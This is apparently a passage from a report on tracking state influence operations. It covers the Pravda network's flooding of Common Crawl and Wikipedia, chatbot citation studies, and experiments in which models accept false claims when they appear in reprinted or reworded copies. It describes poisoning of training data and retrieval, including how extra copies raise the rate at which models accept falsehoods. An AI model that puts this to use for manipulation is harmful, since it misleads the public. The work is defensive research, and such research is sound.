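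People can also appear in a network's material without having agreed to it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* (2026) describes a sham research institute that a Russia-linked operation built with ChatGPT. Its website listed real experts without their consent, including some from the Council. A program that mapped the institute's contacts would have included them in the network.

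A wrongly named outlet may lose advertisers, readers and social media accounts, and its staff may face prosecution in countries that treat foreign influence as a crime. It could also disappear from chatbot answers, because a list of sites to exclude would work just as well on one added by mistake. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the non-profit Global Disinformation Index, describes a test of a list of 191 sites for Claude to exclude from its web searches. Without the list, 30 of 34 answers drew on those sites, and with it only one did.

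Governments can misuse the same methods. Software that finds every copy of a Russian Telegram post will also find every copy of a banned article, along with the accounts that shared it. Bezhan, in *Anthropic Disrupts Iran’s Use Of Claude To Spread Propaganda, Spy On Dissidents*, reports that Iran tried to use AI models for propaganda and for spying on dissidents. A monitoring group can reduce the danger by tracking outlets instead of private individuals and by deleting personal data it doesn't need.

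Democratic governments face a different complaint, that they censor people. In 2026 Sarah Rogers, a US under secretary of state, released documents that she said proved the State Department's Global Engagement Center had been "heavily involved" in censorship by proxy during the 2020 election. The government had already closed the centre, which dealt with foreign propaganda. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026) rejects the charge and writes that even the pro-Trump influencer who received the documents found nothing in them. DiResta helped run the research partnership that Rogers accused of acting as the proxy, so she is a party to the dispute. Published error rates would not settle this kind of dispute, but they would let critics check whether the mistakes fall mostly on one political side.

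### Articles published, people reached, minds changed

The number of articles a monitoring system counts does not measure their influence. In the summer of 2023, the five western-facing Pravda sites published about 51,000 articles a month. That November they received about 155,000 visits in total, or roughly three visits per article. Riddle, a publication on Russian affairs, describes a network that produces about three million articles a year and attracts almost no genuine traffic.

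Covert social media accounts do little better. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* examines Russian and Chinese posts over three years. The typical inauthentic account received one like, share or other reaction for every 3 to 50 posts. About 15 pro-Russian accounts a year were exceptions, with tens of thousands of followers and an average of 17 to 22 reactions per post. Some of those reactions came from other fake accounts. An average over a whole network would hide these accounts, so a monthly report should list the most successful ones separately.

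So far, generative AI has changed how propaganda is produced more clearly than how it is received. In the cases examined for the company Graphika in *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), campaigns became faster and larger but not, as researchers had expected, more sophisticated. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) reviews the use of AI in influence operations up to October 2026. It concludes that AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but that whether these campaigns affect public opinion remains open. One example is a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova who produced articles with Claude.

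Some operations are exceptions to the pattern of low reach. According to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI rated the Russian and Iranian operations it exposed in October 2026 at 4 and 5 out of 6 for severity. These were the first campaigns the company had reported that it considered high-impact. Both had placed their material with real people and outlets, which gave them readers that the Pravda sites lack.

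The best measurement of a campaign's effect concerns Storm-1516, the Russian operation that stages videos and plants stories in foreign outlets. In Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University explain their study of 11 invented stories about Volodymyr Zelenskyy's supposed luxury purchases. One of them had his wife spending a million dollars on Cartier jewellery. Before that story, almost nobody on X mentioned Cartier together with Zelenskyy, and it is hard to tell the story without the word. The researchers could therefore measure its spread without collecting millions of posts:

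1. They counted the posts that mentioned Zelenskyy.
2. They counted how many of those also contained the story's keyword.
3. They compared the share in the weeks before the story appeared, when it was close to zero, with the share afterwards.

In the week after it appeared, each of the 11 stories accounted for an average of about 8% of all posts on X about Zelenskyy. Warren and Linvill argue that the operators want to change what people talk about more than what they believe. Politicians may then mistake the conversation for public opinion.

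The 8% does not measure belief, because keyword counts include posts that mock or refute a story. The 11 stories were also well documented and probably more successful than most. VIGINUM counted 77 operations by Storm-1516 up to March 2025, and there is no reason to think each accounted for 8% of a conversation.

Evidence that propaganda changes minds is much scarcer. CREST's *Disinformation* (2025) summarises a talk in which the political scientist Jacob Shapiro said that people often overstate the impact of online influence campaigns and that there is little evidence of major effects. Experiments show that AI can persuade. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a study of nearly 20,000 conversations in which models moved people's views about five points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, but he finds no sign of a comparable effect outside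 such studies. One likely reason is that the participants agreed to a conversation, whereas the operator of an unread website first has to find an audience. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also expects this ability to be harder to turn into influence in the real world.

### Recycled text in training data and on Wikipedia

Propaganda that few people read directly may still reach others through a chatbot. Developers may include an article in the *training data*, the text from which the chatbot's language model learns, or the chatbot may find the article through a web search while it answers a question.

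The Common Crawl archive is a major source of training data for language models. DFRLab found 37 English-language Pravda articles in it in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab predicts that these articles will skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, especially in languages with less training text. The archive holds billions of pages, and if it held only two billion, the Pravda articles would make up 0.002% of them. Developers also filter the archive and remove near-duplicates before training, which should eliminate many verbatim reprints but not translations.

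Even if the Pravda network makes up a small share of an archive, it can still matter for a narrow question. For example, most of the archive's pages about one Ukrainian village might come from the network.

Wikipedia gives the articles another route into chatbots, since developers train models on it and chatbots often cite it. In March 2025, as Nelly P. reports, CheckFirst counted over 1,900 Wikipedia links to the network's sites across 44 languages, and 153 references in Community Notes, the comments that X users attach to misleading posts. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counts 133 links in the English version, 28 each in French and Bashkir, 25 each in Mandarin and Tatar, 19 in German and 17 in Polish. These add up to 275, so most of the links were in other languages. Some links may be harmless, because the network's older sites are portals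 for Russian and Ukrainian towns, and an editor could have cited one for a fact about local history. Finding out how many links support a false claim would require reading the sentences around them.

### What chatbots cite

GDI tested how two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, deal with claims that appear on Kremlin-aligned sites but have little or no mainstream coverage. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of them and Mistral in 71%, but they differed in how they presented it:

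| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
| Of these, answers that flagged or contradicted it | 60% | 20% |
| Of these, answers that presented it as true | 28% | 48% |
| Share of all answers that presented the claim as true | About 20% | About 34% |

The last row follows from the others and is the most important for a reader. When asked about a Ukrainian village that Russia had supposedly captured, Claude reported the Russian claim and added that it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers to the question ranged from saying there was no evidence to an unqualified yes, so anyone who monitors chatbots should ask each question many times. GDI chose questions on which chatbots were likely to fail, so the 70% doesn't describe ordinary use.

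A study by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga used more ordinary questions. Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) summarises the results. For ten weeks around Latvia's election on 3 October 2026, researchers put 54 questions about the election, the parties, history and minority rights to four AI services in three languages. They analysed 18,263 answers:

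| Language of the question | Answers that cited a source owned or influenced by a hostile state | Answers that cited a source owned by one |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% | 17.8% |
| English | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Latvian | 4% | 1.4% |

The gap between the two columns depends on how the researchers judged individual outlets. The source the chatbots cited most often was bb.lv, a Russian-language outlet in Latvia that the researchers assessed as following Kremlin narratives. If that assessment were wrong, the first column would be too high.

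The service also made a large difference. Gemini cited hostile-state sources in 57.5% of its Russian answers, Claude in 41.4%, Google's AI search in 20% and OpenAI's search in 16.8%. All four had access to the same web, so much of this variation must come from how the companies' systems choose sources. Most answers to factual questions were correct even when they cited such a source. But only 5.4% of answers citing the most frequently used state media identified what kind of source it was.

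ISD found a similar result when it asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the war in Ukraine in five western European languages. Almost a fifth of the answers cited sources that ISD attributes to the Russian state, and answers to questions with a pro-Russian slant did so more often.

### Deliberate poisoning or missing information

Researchers disagree about why chatbots cite such sources. One explanation is that operators flood the web with copies so that AI systems will absorb them, a practice called *LLM grooming*. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports that NewsGuard concluded this was the Pravda network's main goal. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, thinks the network's articles are probably flooding training data.

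The other explanation is a *data void*, a subject on which a search returns few credible sources. According to Nelly P.'s summary, Alyukov and colleagues (2025) argue that chatbots cite these sites because credible information on niche topics is missing, not because anyone has manipulated the chatbots. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) also raised the possibility that the alarm over grooming is a moral panic.

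The two sides partly answer different questions, since an operator may intend to poison chatbots and fail, or succeed only where a void exists. A newly invented story always starts in a void because no reliable outlet has had time to cover it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes how, in October 2026, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from a fake video about James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. GDI notes that hostile states can create voids as well as exploit them.

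Experiments could show which mechanism matters more:

| Test | Expected result if the volume of copies drives the answers | Expected result if missing information drives them |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about well-covered and thinly covered subjects | Chatbots repeat the network's claims on both | Chatbots repeat them only on thinly covered subjects |
| Publish accurate articles on a thinly covered subject | Little changes while the copies outnumber them | Chatbots soon cite the accurate articles |
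| Ask the same model with web search switched off | The model still repeats the claim, which it learned in training | The model mostly stops repeating it |
| Train two small models, one without the network's pages | Their answers differ | Their answers are much the same |

The existing studies cover only parts of this. GDI asked only about voids, so it has no well-covered subjects for comparison. The NATO researchers found that the Pravda network supplied just 1% of the references to hostile sources. Most of the others were to openly Russian institutions such as the foreign ministry and Sputnik, which is evidence against the idea that mass copying dominates chatbots' answers, at least through web search. But a lack of other sources doesn't explain everything either, since Claude cited Russia's Central Election Commission on how Latvian elections work, although Latvian authorities publish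 the same information.

In results from Sweden's election, sources linked to hostile states appeared in 20.9% of chatbot answers in Russian, but in under 1% of those in Arabic and Somali. Arabic and Somali are also minority languages in Sweden, so using a minority language is not enough to bring up hostile sources. State-backed publishers have produced a great deal of material in Russian for chatbots to find.

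These tests would not reveal what the operators intend. Low traffic fits a network built for machines, but it also fits a contractor paid per article. Internal documents would be better evidence. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Infiltrates AI and Search Engines With Massive Fabricated News Network* attributes such an effort to Russia based on leaked documents. The Ukrainian government runs UNITED24 Media, so outside researchers would need to examine the documents before anyone relied on them.

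### Models that count copies as confirmation

Even a model that reads several sources can go wrong if it treats each copy as a separate witness. Metales and colleagues tested this with 80 false claims about invented people, which no model could check from memory. They showed each claim in one or more short reports from invented outlets and asked four models whether it was true. The table gives the share of false claims that each model accepted:

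| Evidence shown | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reports from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three identical reports from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three identical reports, with a note that all reprint one agency story | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

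For Llama 3.2, the smallest model, two extra reprints raised acceptance from 6% to 71%. Both the repetition and the number of outlets mattered, which helps an operator who publishes one text under many names. Gemini 2.5 Pro was less influenced by identical text but accepted every claim that came in three different wordings, which an operator can produce with a single prompt.

A note telling the models about the copying helped only partly. It had little effect on Llama 3.2 and phi4, while Gemini 2.5 Pro applied it so strictly that it also rejected every true claim about the invented people. Newer models may do better, but the GDI results show that current ones can still present a state's claim as fact.

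Removing copies before the model sees them works better than a warning. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into real news articles, grouped the articles into chains with their copy detectors, and showed the model only the earliest report from each chain. The figures for phi4 are:

| How the false claim spread | Accepted with all reports shown | Accepted with one report per chain |
|---|---|---|
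| Reprints | 57% | 9% |
| Rewrites by a language model | 67% | 14% |
| Rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% |
| Two outlets that agreed on a lie but did not copy each other | 62% | 61% |

The result for reprints is too favourable, because the researchers had found those chains with the same shared-wording program. The result for rewrites doesn't have this problem, and the gain there came entirely from comparing names and figures. The method lowered the share of true claims that phi4 accepted by 2.4 percentage points, and the share that Llama 3.2 accepted by 10 points.

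A detector has to miss very few copies, because a single missed copy looks like a second source. If it finds each reprint 92% of the time and the misses are independent, the chance of missing at least one of ten is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. A rule that accepts any claim with two apparently separate sources would let through more than half of the lies reprinted ten times, and an operator could get more accepted by publishing more copies of each.

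In the fertiliser example, a chatbot that searches for the number of workers might find items B, C and D, which give 340, and item E, which gives 304. A model that counts outlets would choose 340 by three to one. Grouping the copies leaves one source for each figure, and the model has to compare those sources. Item E's figure comes from the company's notice, while the other three items repeat an unsourced Telegram post.
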